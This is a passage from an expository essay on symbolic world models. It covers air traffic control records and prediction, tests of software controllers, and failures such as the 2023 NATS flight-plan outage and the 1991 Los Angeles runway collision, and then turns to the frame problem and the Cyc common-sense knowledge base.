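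The warning depends heavily on the wind. If an unforecast wind from the west slows Flight 123 by 30 knots, the two aircraft will pass 6.4 miles apart and the warning will have been unnecessary. If the wind comes from the north and slows Flight 456 instead, they will pass 0.7 miles apart.

A missing entry can do more damage than the wind. Say the controller tells Flight 123 by radio to turn 20 degrees to avoid a storm, and doesn't enter the turn. After five minutes the aircraft has flown 40 miles, and its distance from the predicted position is

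$$2 \times 40 \times \sin 10^\circ \approx 13.9 \text{ miles}$$

The error passes five miles in less than two minutes. The tracking filter will follow the turn, and the program can flag that the aircraft has left its route. But position reports don't show when the pilots intend to turn back, and whether there will be a conflict in ten minutes depends on that.

For this reason controllers have two kinds of warning. A short-term alert extends the measured track by a couple of minutes and largely ignores the plan. It works even if nobody entered the turn, but it can raise false alarms. For example, if an aircraft is climbing to 34,000 feet directly below another at 35,000, the alert can go off because it projects that the climb will continue. A longer-range program uses the route and cleared altitude, so it can predict 20 minutes ahead and account for the aircraft leveling off. However, its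 predictions can be wrong if a controller forgets to enter a change.

Predictions can be poor even when the entries are right. Pepper and colleagues compared a week of real descents by Boeing 737-800s, the most common type in London's airspace, with predictions that started from the recorded positions, routes and clearances. Eurocontrol's widely used performance model was wrong about the rate of descent by an average of 1,009 feet per minute. If an error of that size persisted for one minute, the predicted altitude would be off by the entire minimum vertical separation between aircraft. Their own model, which adjusts Eurocontrol's with patterns learned from past flights, reduced the average error to 566 feet per minute and the error in airspeed from 23 knots to 17. Descents are the hardest phase to predict because procedures for them differ between airlines and airspaces.

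Controllers deal with this by choosing instructions that don't need an accurate prediction. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026), a study of software controllers that follows the British training course, explains that trainees learn to "ensure" separation, meaning that the aircraft will stay apart even if the controller gives no further instructions. A controller who expects Flights 123 and 456 to pass 6.4 miles apart is relying on the wind being as predicted. If the controller holds one of them 1,000 feet below the other until they have crossed, they will stay separated regardless of the wind.

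### Keeping the record true

A flight strip is a narrow slip of paper, or a picture of one on a screen, that lists the main details of one flight. The controller writes each new instruction on it, so the row of strips shows what every pilot in the sector is supposed to be doing. British trainees still learn on paper strips, which they use both to record instructions and to find conflicts, such as two flights due at the same point at the same altitude.

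The best-known field study of strips is Wendy Mackay's *Is Paper Safer?* (1999). Mackay followed a team of en route controllers near Paris for four months and compared their work with that in eight other control rooms in France and the Netherlands. Controllers did much more than read the strips. They pushed one out of line to mark a problem, for instance, and two people could work on the same board without discussing it. Mackay concluded that nobody understood the work well enough to do away with the paper, and proposed connecting it to the computer, whose record doesn't change when controllers write on ordinary paper.

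In an American simulation, however, experienced controllers from the Atlanta center did about as well without strips as with them. *Controlling Traffic Without Flight Progress Strips* (Albright and colleagues, 1995) reports that without strips they called up flight plans on the computer more often and took longer to grant pilots' requests. The two results are compatible. Controllers can evidently do without paper for a short session if the computer has the same information, and many centers have since moved to electronic strips. But a short session provides little evidence of how much paper helps when the computer fails.

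Controllers check radio instructions by readback. The controller says "climb to 37,000 feet", the pilot repeats it, and the controller listens for mistakes. This makes it likely that both have the same altitude in mind, but someone still has to enter it in the computer. Controllers can also send instructions from their computer to the cockpit as text messages, and sending one can update the record at the same time. They use text mostly for routine matters, since speech is faster when time is short.

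At the end of a shift, the controller briefs a replacement, who has usually been watching and listening for a few minutes. They go through a checklist that covers the weather, closed airspace, and anything agreed but not yet done. The computer has no field for some of this, such as a suspicion that the crew of Flight 456 is having trouble with the accent.

### Order, and its price

Air traffic suits a symbolic model better than a household does. It involves few kinds of object, mostly aircraft, whose names are assigned by authorities and broadcast by the aircraft themselves. Routes run between published points. Pilots do what the controller tells them or explain why they can't. Controllers also give few kinds of instruction, and the British simulation needs only eleven, such as flying a given heading or climbing to a given level. Most changes that matter are therefore actions the model already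 has a name for, which is what the logical solutions to the frame problem assume.

Keeping this order is expensive, because somebody has to equip the aircraft, file the plans, allocate the codes and train the controllers. In Britain the basic course, which is only the first stage of that training, takes five months. The order also makes flying less flexible, since fixed routes are easier to predict but often longer than the direct line. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes a software controller that would take this further by using predefined satellite-guided routes, so that it can resolve a conflict by choosing from a list of options instead of calculating a new path. This in effect simplifies the airspace to suit the program, much as Shakey's designers painted the boxes and evened out the lighting.

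Objects that don't transmit their identity and altitude are much harder for the computer to represent. A light aircraft with its transponder off appears only as a radar echo, and a flock of birds may look similar.

### New software for American controllers

Much of the equipment that maintains the American record is old. The US Government Accountability Office's *Air Traffic Control* (2024) reported that the FAA had judged 51 of its 138 systems unsustainable, for reasons such as a lack of spare parts. The FAA now wants to replace ERAM (the system that failed at the Los Angeles center in 2014) and STARS with a single Common Automation Platform. This would remove the boundary between the two systems, which every airliner's record currently crosses at least twice.

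The FAA's *BNATCS fact sheet* promises a new national system, including software, by the end of 2028, which looks ambitious. In April 2026, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said that a few parts were a "little behind" but that the project was mostly on track (Government Executive, 2026). At the same event, he warned that vital software updates remained underfunded, according to the Washington Examiner's *Air traffic control overhaul gains ground as safety concerns persist* (2026). In October, *Air Traffic Management of the Future* (2026), an article by the contractor Leidos, still described the common platform as something the FAA was seeking.

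A different project has moved faster. Reuters' *US FAA taps ASI for software overhaul to improve flight schedules* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the FAA gave Air Space Intelligence a 12-year, $875 million contract for a system named SMART. SMART predicts congestion from airline schedules, weather and airport capacity, and helps adjust departure times and routes before aircraft take off. When it launched in September, critics quoted in Rose's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026) said it wouldn't solve the bigger problems with air traffic control. SMART does a different job from ERAM, because a better schedule may put fewer aircraft in a busy sector but won't correct the cleared altitude of an aircraft already there.

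### Software controllers

Carvell and colleagues state that no system in operation makes a controller's decisions. Existing tools predict paths and point out conflicts, and people decide what to do. Project Bluebird, a partnership of NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, is testing whether programs could also make those decisions, using the simulated airspace that Pepper and colleagues describe.

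The project tested two programs on an adapted version of the British basic course. Hawk follows rules that the team drew up from interviews with controllers. Falcon searches for the most efficient set of safe paths. Each program handled three unfamiliar 30-minute exercises while an instructor watched and wrote a report. An assessor then graded the program on safety, controlling, planning and coordination with neighboring sectors. In January 2025 Hawk failed all four and Falcon passed only coordination. The team revised Hawk's rules in response to the comments, and in August Hawk passed everything except safety.

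Hawk never let two aircraft get too close in the August exercises, so it would have scored perfectly on a test that counted only violations of the minimum separation. It failed because the assessor found one unsafe instruction and six cases in which it had not ensured separation. The instructors agreed in their judgments much more than chance would predict, but far from perfectly. When at least seven of them graded each of 19 recorded exercises, the average correlation between their scores was 0.59. They were no less consistent when grading programs than when grading human trainees.

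The exercises also spared the programs most of the work of keeping the record accurate. Hawk and Falcon sent instructions directly to the simulator, so they didn't have to listen to a readback, and the simulator updated the flight strips. The assessment did not include verifying the identity of arriving aircraft or handling those without a working transponder. Hawk's three passes are good evidence that rules can capture a lot of a controller's technique when the record is correct, but they don't show how Hawk would cope with a label on the wrong aircraft.

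Neither program learned its decisions from data. The Bluebird team has also built agents that learn by trial and error, but the two rounds of grading didn't include them. Learning this way is practical because the simulator can run a single sector about 50 times faster than real time. Aerospace America reported that the partners planned to feed an agent live traffic data in 2026.

Researchers have tested language models on a simpler version of the task, keeping small simulated drones apart. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction* (2026), a model without special training had many near-collisions and rarely completed a flight safely. Training it on examples of suitable decisions gave the best results in all three traffic scenarios, ahead of a second method based on rewards. The trained model also had fewer near-collisions with drones that followed fixed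 rules, which matters because any learned controller would have to operate alongside older systems for years.

So far, learning has been most useful for predicting how aircraft move, as in the model that nearly halved the error in descent rates. The callsign, route and clearance in that simulation are still explicit entries, and the prediction starts from them. If the cleared altitude is out of date, the simulation will predict a flight to the wrong height, even with a better model of the Boeing 737.

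## What has gone wrong when air traffic control data did not match the sky?

On August 28, 2023, the plan for a single flight to Paris stopped NATS from processing any flight plans automatically for almost six hours. The airline had filled in the plan correctly, but the program that extracts the British part of each route mistook a waypoint in North Dakota for one in France.

### Two waypoints called DVL

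A waypoint is a named point that pilots use to navigate. Most have five-letter codes, but some older ones have three. The *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), which an outside panel wrote for the British regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority, estimates that more than 3,000 waypoints worldwide share a code with another. International standards call for duplicates to be far apart so that pilots and controllers don't confuse them.

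The flight was from Los Angeles to Paris Orly. Eurocontrol's computer added many European waypoints to the airline's list and sent NATS both versions. In outline, they looked like this:

```
filed by the airline:      ... DVL ... APSOV ...
expanded by Eurocontrol:   ... DVL ... APSOV ... SITET  ETRAT  DVL ...
```

The first DVL is Devil's Lake, North Dakota. The second is Deauville, on the coast of Normandy, about 4,000 nautical miles farther along the route. The extraction program worked through the lists as follows:

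1. It searched the expanded list for the point where the route enters British airspace, found APSOV, and confirmed that APSOV was in the filed list too.
2. It searched the expanded list for the exit point and found SITET. The filed list did not contain SITET, which was no error, because airlines don't have to name the exit point.
3. It tried the next waypoint, ETRAT, which was also missing from the filed list.
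4. It tried the one after that, DVL, meaning Deauville. The filed list contained a DVL, so the program accepted it as the exit point.

But the DVL in the filed list was Devil's Lake. The program had placed the flight's exit from British airspace in North Dakota, before the aircraft had crossed the Atlantic. It could not extract a British section of the route, so it raised a "critical exception" and disconnected itself from the controllers' computer. A backup with its own hardware and power supply took over and received the same plan. It ran the same software, so it stopped too, less than 20 seconds after the plan first arrived.

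NATS lists six conditions that had to coincide. For example, if the airline had named the exit point, the search would have ended at step 2. If the airline had listed Deauville as well as Devil's Lake, the program would presumably have found the right one, because it searched the filed list backwards from the end. The two waypoints also had to be on opposite sides of Britain, with one close to the exit.

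NATS's design document described how to handle duplicate waypoints, but the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, left this logic out of the code. With it, the program would have ignored any duplicate that came before the entry point. Testers ran many past and simulated plans through the program, but none had this combination.

In July 2024 the panel reported that the original 2018 version of the program contained a separate check that would have caught the nonsensical result, passed the plan to a person and continued processing the others. NATS had not known about this check, which disappeared when the manufacturer rewrote much of the software in 2021. Until then, such a plan would not have caused a failure. This undermines NATS's conclusion in its first report that nobody could have filed such a plan before, which it based on the fact that the program and its backup had never both failed.

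The program attached a name to the wrong place, an error called misreference. Logical theories of action assume this cannot happen, because in logic a name stands for exactly one thing. Nothing in the sky had changed, so no solution to the frame problem would have helped.

### Almost six hours

The four hours of plans already in the controllers' computer immediately began to go out of date. The extraction program normally passes on airlines' frequent changes to routes and departure times, but staff now had to type them in. They could enter about 60 plans an hour, compared with around 800 for the program at busy times. One misreference had therefore led to a growing number of outdated facts about other flights.

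| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:32 | The program and its backup stop |
| 08:59 | Engineers first try restarting the software |
| 11:00 | NATS limits traffic to 360 flights an hour |
| 11:47 | A specialist engineer arrives, after a drive through heavy traffic |
| 12:30 | The limit falls to 60 flights an hour |
| 12:39 | NATS contacts the manufacturer |
| 13:00 | The limit falls to 30 flights an hour |
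| 14:27 | Automatic processing resumes |
| 18:03 | NATS lifts the last restrictions |

Restarting the extraction program could not work because a separate message system kept each plan at the front of its queue until the program confirmed that it had finished with it. After each restart, the message system sent the Paris plan again, and the program stopped again. The log recorded the failure but did not identify the plan. NATS's engineers had set up a queue to hold back new messages, without realizing that the Paris plan was in a different queue. Once the manufacturer's engineers joined, they needed about 20 minutes to find the remedy, which was to move that plan out of the way.

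Airlines canceled more than 1,500 flights that Monday, and about 575 of the 5,500 that operated were late. The Civil Aviation Authority estimated that the failure affected over 700,000 passengers, some for several days. The panel put the total cost at £75 million to £100 million, of which airlines bore about £65 million. NATS found no safety incidents caused by the failure.

Storing more than four hours of plans would probably not have helped much, because the extra plans would have gone out of date too. NATS calculated that hiring about 200 more people to type could replace 80% of the program's capacity in the busiest seven months of the year, for £10.75 million annually. Over the five years the program had been running, that would have come to about £54 million, less than this one failure cost. The panel nevertheless accepted that the hiring wasn't justified, partly because so much typing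 would introduce errors. NATS also had little financial reason to pay for the extra staff, since its own penalty for the year was about £1.8 million.

### Stop everything, or set one plan aside?

The program's designers had meant it to stop. Controllers rely on the route in the record when they decide how to keep aircraft apart, so a false route can be more dangerous than none. NATS (2023) said that the program could not pass the plan to controllers, because it might give them incorrect information, and could not reject it without knowing the consequences.

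Rejecting a flight plan carries risks. If the program had silently discarded the plan, the aircraft would have arrived in a sector whose controller had no record of it, and later messages amending the plan would have had nothing to amend. NATS told the panel that the program could not determine whether one plan was bad or many, and that many bad plans might mean the program itself was faulty.

These are good reasons not to pass the plan on or lose it, but they don't justify stopping all the others. The aircraft was still four hours away. The seven available terminals could handle sixty plans an hour between them, or about seven minutes per plan. If the program had set the plan aside and sounded an alarm, someone could have typed it in well before nine o'clock. A simple limit, such as stopping the program only after several plans had failed in a row, would have dealt with the worry about many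 bad plans.

NATS conceded within a week that it would have been better to identify and remove the one message. It still defended the shutdown, given how the software was built, because the error kept the program from finishing the checks that would have taken the plan off the queue. After discussing this with NATS at length, the panel was not persuaded and concluded that the design should have included some form of quarantine. The manufacturer also agreed, with hindsight, that the designers should have prevented the backup from receiving a plan that had just stopped the main program. Both companies pointed out that the backup was there mainly to cover hardware failures, which it would have done well.

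The panel made 34 recommendations. It said NATS should review how it checks software from suppliers and explain which of its systems have backups that run different software. It also said NATS should match the hours of its specialist engineers to the amount of air traffic, since the engineer who was needed had been on call at home because it was a public holiday. The panel wanted NATS to warn airlines earlier too, since some regional airports had learned of the failure from BBC News. Many of the other recommendations concern the treatment of stranded passengers.

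NATS installed a permanent fix within about three weeks. The fix deals with duplicate waypoints, but a future flight plan may be unusual in some other way. The regulator therefore said it would work with NATS to make sure the program could keep running after unanticipated errors.

### A spy plane without a usable altitude

The U-2 is an American spy plane that flies at about 60,000 feet, far above airliners. ERAM, the computer system at the Los Angeles air traffic control center, failed on April 30, 2014, while processing the flight plan of a U-2 on a training flight over the southwestern United States.

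Accounts of what the flight plan contained differ. Government Executive's *FAA Says U-2 Spy Plane Definitely Scrambled Air Traffic Control Computers* quotes an FAA statement that the aircraft was flying under visual flight rules, which make pilots responsible for seeing and avoiding other aircraft. The computer treated the flight as "a more typical low altitude operation" and began calculating a route below 10,000 feet. CBS News' *FAA says U-2 spy plane data snarled L.A. air traffic* adds that the computer detected a conflict between the visual rules and the altitude of 60,000 feet, which implies that the computer had been given the altitude.

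Two people familiar with the incident gave Reuters a different account, which Carrier Management republished. One of them said the flight plan contained no altitude. A controller typed in about 60,000 feet, but the computer began checking every altitude from the ground up. The plan was also unusually complicated, because the U-2 was to enter and leave the center's airspace several times. This brought the plan close to a limit on how much data the system could accept for one aircraft, and the extra processing pushed it over that limit.

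The FAA's repair supports the insiders' claim that the flight plan had no altitude. The agency changed ERAM to require an altitude in every flight plan, which would make little sense if this plan already had one. Both accounts could be partly right if ERAM assumed that a visual flight was low and kept that assumption after the controller typed in the real altitude. The assumption would usually be correct, because American rules forbid visual flight between 18,000 and 60,000 feet and very few aircraft can fly higher. The accounts still disagree about whether the computer searched only low altitudes or all of them.

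Either search would have been large, because the program relies on altitude to rule out most other aircraft. Suppose there are 200 aircraft in the region and the U-2's route crosses it ten times. If the U-2's altitude is entered as 60,000 feet, the program can rule out all 200 at once. If the U-2 might be at any altitude, the program has to check 2,000 possible encounters and consider a change of route for each conflict. The FAA said that the calculations used up a large amount of memory and interrupted the computer's other work. ERAM then restarted repeatedly, without success.

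Controllers switched to a backup that still displayed the aircraft, and passed flight details to neighboring centers by telephone and on paper slips. The FAA grounded flights across the country that were bound for the region. Los Angeles International Airport reported 27 cancellations, 212 delays and 27 diversions (Jefferson Public Radio, 2014). The system was working again after 46 minutes, and the FAA later added memory to it.

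The failure began with missing knowledge, since the program lacked an altitude it could use. Security experts told Reuters that the system could reasonably limit the data for one flight, but that exceeding the limit should not disable everything else. One of them, Jeff Moss, thought routine testing should have caught the mistake. Testers normally try absurd values, such as minus one foot or a million feet, to see what the program does.

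### A runway that was no longer clear

People also keep a mental picture of where aircraft are, and it can go out of date in the same way. On the evening of February 1, 1991, a controller in the Los Angeles airport tower told the pilots of SkyWest Flight 5569, a small turboprop, to taxi onto runway 24 Left and wait. The same controller then cleared USAir Flight 1493, a Boeing 737, to land on that runway, as *B733 / SW4, Los Angeles CA USA, 1991* recounts.

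It was dark, but AOPA's *By the Book* gives the visibility as 15 miles. The 737 touched down at 6:07 p.m. and almost immediately hit the smaller aircraft. The 737's pilots had no time to avoid it. The collision and fire killed 34 of the 101 people on the two aircraft, including all 12 on the SkyWest flight.

In the minutes before the collision, the controller had been dealing with a mislaid flight strip and with another aircraft whose pilots had left the radio frequency. The runway had been empty earlier, and the controller cleared the 737 as if it still were. This stale fact was odd because the controller had given the instruction that made it false. A busy person can forget such a change, but a program like STRIPS would have kept the statement that Flight 5569 was on the runway until a later action deleted it.

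The National Transportation Safety Board's *AAR·91/08 Runway Collision of B733 and SW4 at Los Angeles CA USA* (1992) covers the controller's workload and supervision, the airport's equipment, and how hard it was to see the lights of the waiting aircraft. The board blamed the tower's managers and the FAA more than the controller. Its statement of probable cause, which the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives reproduces, begins with the managers' failure to put in place the backup procedures that national standards required. It also cites the FAA's failure to direct and oversee those managers properly. In the board's view, these failures made it possible for a controller to lose track of the traffic with nobody else in a position to notice.

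A simple rule against clearing one aircraft to land while another is on the runway would have caught the error. Many large airports now have systems that apply a similar rule to radar and transponder data and sound an alarm when they detect a conflict. These systems need an accurate record of which aircraft are on the runway, so they can fail in the usual ways a symbolic world model does. But that record is unlikely to omit an aircraft at the same moment the controller forgets it.

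### A router in Arkansas

On November 13, 2026, the FAA held departures across the United States for more than four hours. As far as anyone has reported, no flight's callsign, route or altitude was wrong.

The trouble began at a remote site in El Dorado, Arkansas, where a contractor was replacing an old copper connection with fiber. *FAA must rethink when upgrades are made after nationwide ground stop* (Silverman, 2026) reports that a router there began broadcasting data across the FAA's network. A similar problem appeared in Amarillo, Texas, where the contractor had done the same kind of work weeks earlier. The data overwhelmed older equipment and disrupted the communication systems controllers use to guide pilots.

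The Week's *FAA* (2026) reports that all 3,500 aircraft in the air landed safely. The FAA counted about 12,462 cancellations, but said the grounding had not directly caused all of them. The agency turned off broadcasting on 69 routers as a precaution. Two days after the failure, investigators had found no sign of malicious activity and were still looking for the root cause.

Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, group this failure with others at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and Apple in the same week. They report that these seemed to come from routine updates, security patches or other malfunctions, and that the government saw no sign that they were linked. A bank's computers don't represent waypoints or cleared altitudes, so such failures are poor evidence about models of the sky.

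### How much of this was the model's fault?

Two questions can help sort the four cases. The first is what would have happened if every statement in the data had been true, complete and attached to the right thing. The second is what better engineering or procedures could have done without correcting the data.

| Case | With perfect data | With better safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2023 | No failure | Someone types in one plan by hand |
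| Los Angeles center, 2014 | No failure | At worst, false warnings about one flight |
| Los Angeles runway, 1991 | No collision | A second person or an alarm might have caught the error |
| United States, 2026 | The same failure | The network contains the flood of data |

By this test, mistakes about the world triggered the first three failures but not the grounding of 2026. However, the two computer failures grew so large because of ordinary software design, which in each system let one awkward flight plan interrupt the processing of all the others. Programs with no model of the world can fail in the same way, as when one corrupt document blocks a shared printer's queue. ERAM had seven failures in the years from 2014, including one in August 2015 that involved a software tool at the controllers' workstations.

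The way the British program matched names does come from using symbols. It compared two three-letter codes and found them identical. A person reading the plan would have known that a flight doesn't leave Britain by way of North Dakota, and might not have noticed that the codes matched. But ambiguous names can also confuse people. Two flights with similar callsigns on one frequency can confuse pilots and controllers, who often have only the name to go by.

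Explicit statements also made the British error easier to catch and repair. Because the route was an ordered list with an entry and an exit, the program could detect that the exit came first. Once engineers knew which plan was responsible, they could trace the mistake to a missing rule and add it. The controller in 1991 had no such check, and no one noticed that the 737 had been cleared to land on an occupied runway until it was on the ground.

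### Fifteen million plans

The British program had processed more than 15 million flight plans in five years before it stopped, so it was extremely reliable by most standards. But that one failure cost the equivalent of £5 to £7 for every plan processed. Brittle systems can succeed millions of times and then cause a loss far out of proportion to the error. Similarly, in the United States, a single U-2 among tens of thousands of daily flights interrupted the work of a whole center.

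The version that failed had also been tested less thoroughly than the figure of 15 million suggests. It dated from 2021, so it had handled only some of those plans. The earlier version had the check that would have prevented the shutdown.

The program could also accept a plan and process it incorrectly. The Paris plan attracted attention because its false exit point produced an impossible route. If a mix-up had produced a route that was wrong but plausible, the program would have sent it to the controllers and counted it as a success. A controller might then have noticed the mistake when the aircraft turned toward a different waypoint, and corrected the entry by hand. Mistakes like that rarely lead to a public inquiry, so these reports don't show how common they are.

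## Can common sense be written down?

The engineers who repaired the British flight plan program had to add one missing rule, but a household robot needs a great many. It needs rules saying that a spoon moves with the cup it is in, that a box in a doorway blocks the door, and that a robot that brushes against a freshly painted wall picks up paint and leaves a mark. The solutions to the logical frame problem determine the form of such rules, but somebody still has to write them, along with their exceptions. For example, the spoon falls out if the robot tips the cup, and the paint stops marking things once it has dried, which takes longer in a cold room.

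These rules concern cups and paint in general, so strictly they aren't part of a symbolic world model, but a program needs them to keep its statements about a particular cup true.

In *The Frame Problem Today*, a 1987 draft, McCarthy wrote that the frame problem is "most severe" for large databases of common sense. In a small program, one designer chooses all the fluents and can avoid the problem in several ways. McCarthy wanted a program to which people could add new fluents one at a time, without knowing what else was in it. Suppose somebody adds the fluent `wet` to a database that already describes thousands of actions. Mopping changes whether a floor is wet, but the person adding `wet` may not know that somebody else described mopping years ago.

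In *Artificial Intelligence, Logic and Formalizing Common Sense*, McCarthy (1990) called a collection of general facts that any program could use "still a goal". One difficulty is that useful knowledge is often partial. A three-year-old may know that a store clerk takes money for goods and will object if a customer leaves without paying, but not know that the clerk is an employee, or what an employee is.

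### Naive physics

Patrick Hayes, McCarthy's coauthor in 1969, thought AI researchers had been working on too small a scale. In *The Naive Physics Manifesto* (1979), he proposed that they first write down in logic a large part of what ordinary people know about the physical world, such as how objects support each other and how liquids flow, and worry later about how a program would use that knowledge.

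Hayes worked on liquids himself. They are awkward because they have no shape of their own, and because two cupfuls poured together become one body of liquid. He classified them by whether they are still or moving, in one body or scattered in drops, and held up by something or falling. He also replaced situations, which cover the whole world at once, with "histories". A history is a region of space over a stretch of time in which something happens, such as coffee running across a table until the last drip reaches the floor. Histories affect each other only where they meet. The coffee never reaches a book in the next room, so nobody has to write a frame axiom about the two, although the program does have to work out how far the coffee will run.

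Drew McDermott had supported this kind of work, but he gave up on it in *A Critique of Pure Reason* (1987). He thought it had made little progress because it assumed that much of ordinary thinking is deduction, or close to it, and he had come to believe that little of it is. For example, you might find a wet floor and conclude that somebody spilled coffee, but you can't deduce that from the wet floor. He also doubted that anyone could write down the right knowledge without deciding how a program would use it.

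One of McCarthy's own examples shows why it matters how facts are used. A sealed can is sterile if all the bacteria in it are dead, and heating the can kills any bacterium inside. From this, a person concludes at once that heating the can sterilizes it. A Prolog program given the same facts goes through the bacteria one by one. McCarthy took this as a reason to use a fuller logic than Prolog's, but it also supports McDermott's view, since the person and the program have the same facts and only the person uses them sensibly.

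### Cyc

Douglas Lenat tried to settle the question by writing common sense down. He started the Cyc project (the name comes from "encyclopedia") in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium in Texas. Wolfram (2023) writes in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* that he thinks Lenat at first saw the main problem as how to search for correct inferences.

Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, argued that expert systems are brittle because they have nothing to fall back on when their specialist rules don't cover a case. A doctor facing such a case can use general knowledge or an analogy with another field, such as thinking of an infection as an invading army to be contained. Cyc was meant to let programs do both. The team planned to encode what each article in a one-volume encyclopedia stated, and then the background knowledge it assumed.

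The encyclopedia had about 30,000 articles, most of them one paragraph long. At one paragraph per person per day and 200 working days a year, the work would take 150 person-years. The plan allowed about a decade. In 1985 a typical article required dozens of new commonsense concepts. The team guessed that after a few thousand articles this would fall to one new concept for every ten articles.

Articles turned out to rely on many layers of unstated knowledge. McCarthy had suggested a pair of sentences about Napoleon dying on St. Helena and Wellington being saddened. A reader sees at once that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard of his death. To derive this, Cyc needed rules that people react only to events they are aware of, that they must be alive to be aware of anything, and that news about famous people reaches their enemies. The team then asked why anyone would pass the news on, which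 led to rules about curiosity and self-importance, and then to a tree of human goals.

Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, gives simpler examples. You have to be awake to eat. Cutting a lump of peanut butter in half gives you two lumps of peanut butter, but cutting a table in half doesn't give you two tables. Reference books leave such facts out because anyone who can read the books already knows them.

### Assertions and contexts

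In CycL, the project's language, the name of the relation comes first. In simplified form, the fact that John gave Mary a book looks like this:

```
(isa Giving123 GivingEvent)
(giver Giving123 John)
(receiver Giving123 Mary)
(objectGiven Giving123 Book134)
```

Because the event has its own name, somebody can add later that it happened in August, or in a library, without touching the other lines. General rules use variables, which begin with a question mark:

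```
(implies (isa ?X Human) (mortal ?X))
```

Most assertions are true only by default. The team first gave each one a numerical degree of certainty, but this became unmanageable because dozens of people were making up the numbers. Later versions instead record that one assertion is more likely than another, and the program weighs arguments for and against a conclusion.

Defaults cause the same trouble here as in the law of inertia. An early version of Cyc inferred that a bronze statue melted into slag was still a statue. Its knowledge base included the fact that bronze remains bronze when it melts, but not the fact that a statue has to keep roughly its original shape.

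Other assertions are true in some circumstances and false in others. You can usually see people's noses, but not in total darkness. Cyc therefore puts each assertion in one or more contexts, also called microtheories, each with its own assumptions. One context may assume good light, another may assume darkness, and a third may describe a story with vampires. Assertions in different contexts can conflict without making the whole knowledge base inconsistent, and a specialized context can inherit assertions from a more general one.

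This is a neat way to store disagreements, but a person or program still has to pick the context, and Dreyfus saw a regress in that choice. By 2010 Cyc had more than 20,000 microtheories, some of them 50 levels down the hierarchy, and a trained person could take several minutes to choose the right one. Lenat gives an example from air traffic control training, in which a trainee asks for Flight 803's destination. The trainee may mean the scheduled destination or the place today's aircraft is now heading, since it has just been diverted to O'Hare. The right answer could also be a runway, an airport, a city or a country.

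### Is the parent smiling?

Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, work through an everyday question. A person sees their daughter take her first step. Is that person smiling? A program needs at least six rules:

1. A daughter is one of her parents' children.
2. People love their children.
3. If you see something happen, you know who is doing it and what they are doing.
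4. Taking a first step is a significant accomplishment.
5. You are happy to learn that someone you love has accomplished something significant.
6. People smile when something makes them happy.

Rules 1 and 2 imply that the parent loves the daughter. Rule 3 implies that the parent knows she is walking, and the scene description includes the fact that she has never walked before. Rules 4 and 5 then imply that the parent is happy, and rule 6 implies that the parent smiles. The program actually proves this by assuming that the parent isn't smiling and deriving a contradiction. It can then print the steps as its answer to "why?".

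All six rules have exceptions. If each held 95% of the time, independently of the others, all six would hold together 74% of the time. Lenat and Marcus report that Cyc often produces arguments a hundred steps long, and they warn that long chains can lead to errors. If each step held 99% of the time, again independently, all hundred would hold together only 37% of the time. The length of an argument is therefore no sign of its strength, although its conclusion could still be true for some other reason.

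The program also has to find these six rules among millions, which is the relevance problem again. Cyc had a general theorem prover that could in principle have found them, but more than a million consecutive queries to it timed out. The team quietly switched it off about ten years before the 2023 paper.

More than 1,100 specialized reasoners did the work. One stores every chain of locations in advance, so it can determine whether Austin is in the Milky Way with a single lookup. Another applies the quadratic formula. Whichever can make progress fastest does so, and then all of them are tried on what remains, much like the crowd of specialists that Shanahan and Baars imagined. When Cyc was too slow for a new application, the team showed its reasoning to human experts, asked how they avoided so many steps, and often built another reasoner from the answer. This was sensible engineering, but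 it supports McDermott's suspicion, because facts written without regard to their use were too slow to use.

### Forty years of entries

Published figures for Cyc's size come from Lenat and from outsiders. LessWrong's page on Cyc covers OpenCyc, a subset that the company released to the public. Liu's essay *Cyc*, a self-described obituary for the project, gives totals for the whole period.

| Date | Size | Effort or cost | Source |
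|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 (forecast) | 30,000 encyclopedia articles | 150 person-years | Lenat and colleagues |
| About 1990 | Over 1 million assertions | Up to 30 people entering data at once | Gryz |
| 1995 | About 1 million assertions, 100,000 concepts | 100 person-years | Lenat |
| 2012 (OpenCyc only) | 2 million assertions, 240,000 concepts | Not given | LessWrong |
| 2023 | Tens of millions of assertions | 2,000 person-years | Lenat and Marcus |
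| 2025 | 30 million rules | $200 million | Liu |

The total barely moved between 1990 and 1995 because the team changed languages and had to enter much of the material again.

Lenat compared hand entry to priming a pump. He expected that once Cyc contained enough, it would learn the rest by reading, starting in the mid-1990s. If that had happened, the labor per assertion should have fallen sharply. By 1995 the team had produced about 10,000 assertions per person-year. Based on the later totals in the table, it produced about 15,000 per person-year in the following decades. The cost per assertion fell from roughly $5 before 2010 to 70 cents after 2015, but many of the later entries were probably customers' business rules, which are easier to formalize than common-sense intuitions. In 2023 people were still checking every axiom by hand.

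The plan for Cyc to learn by reading failed mainly because it couldn't understand English well enough. In 2006 Cyc's developers reported that about half of its translations from English into logic were correct.

### What was it good for?

Cyc did find paying customers. From 2004 to 2008 it ran a database on terrorism with more than 200,000 assertions. The Cleveland Clinic used Cyc to turn researchers' questions about heart surgery into database queries. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a possible case of insider dealing that Cyc flagged for a financial firm. An organizational chart showed that two people had once sat next to each other, and Cyc had a rule that people who sit next to each other know each other. A programmer who thought of that rule could have added it to an ordinary database.

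The best evidence for Lenat's approach is how much existing knowledge the Cleveland project reused. The project needed about 120,000 new assertions, half a percent of the store, and Lenat said that 95% of the assertions Cyc used in answering questions were already there. A smaller system built only for heart surgery might have done as well, and at least one former employee suspected that some customers would have been better off with a specialized system.

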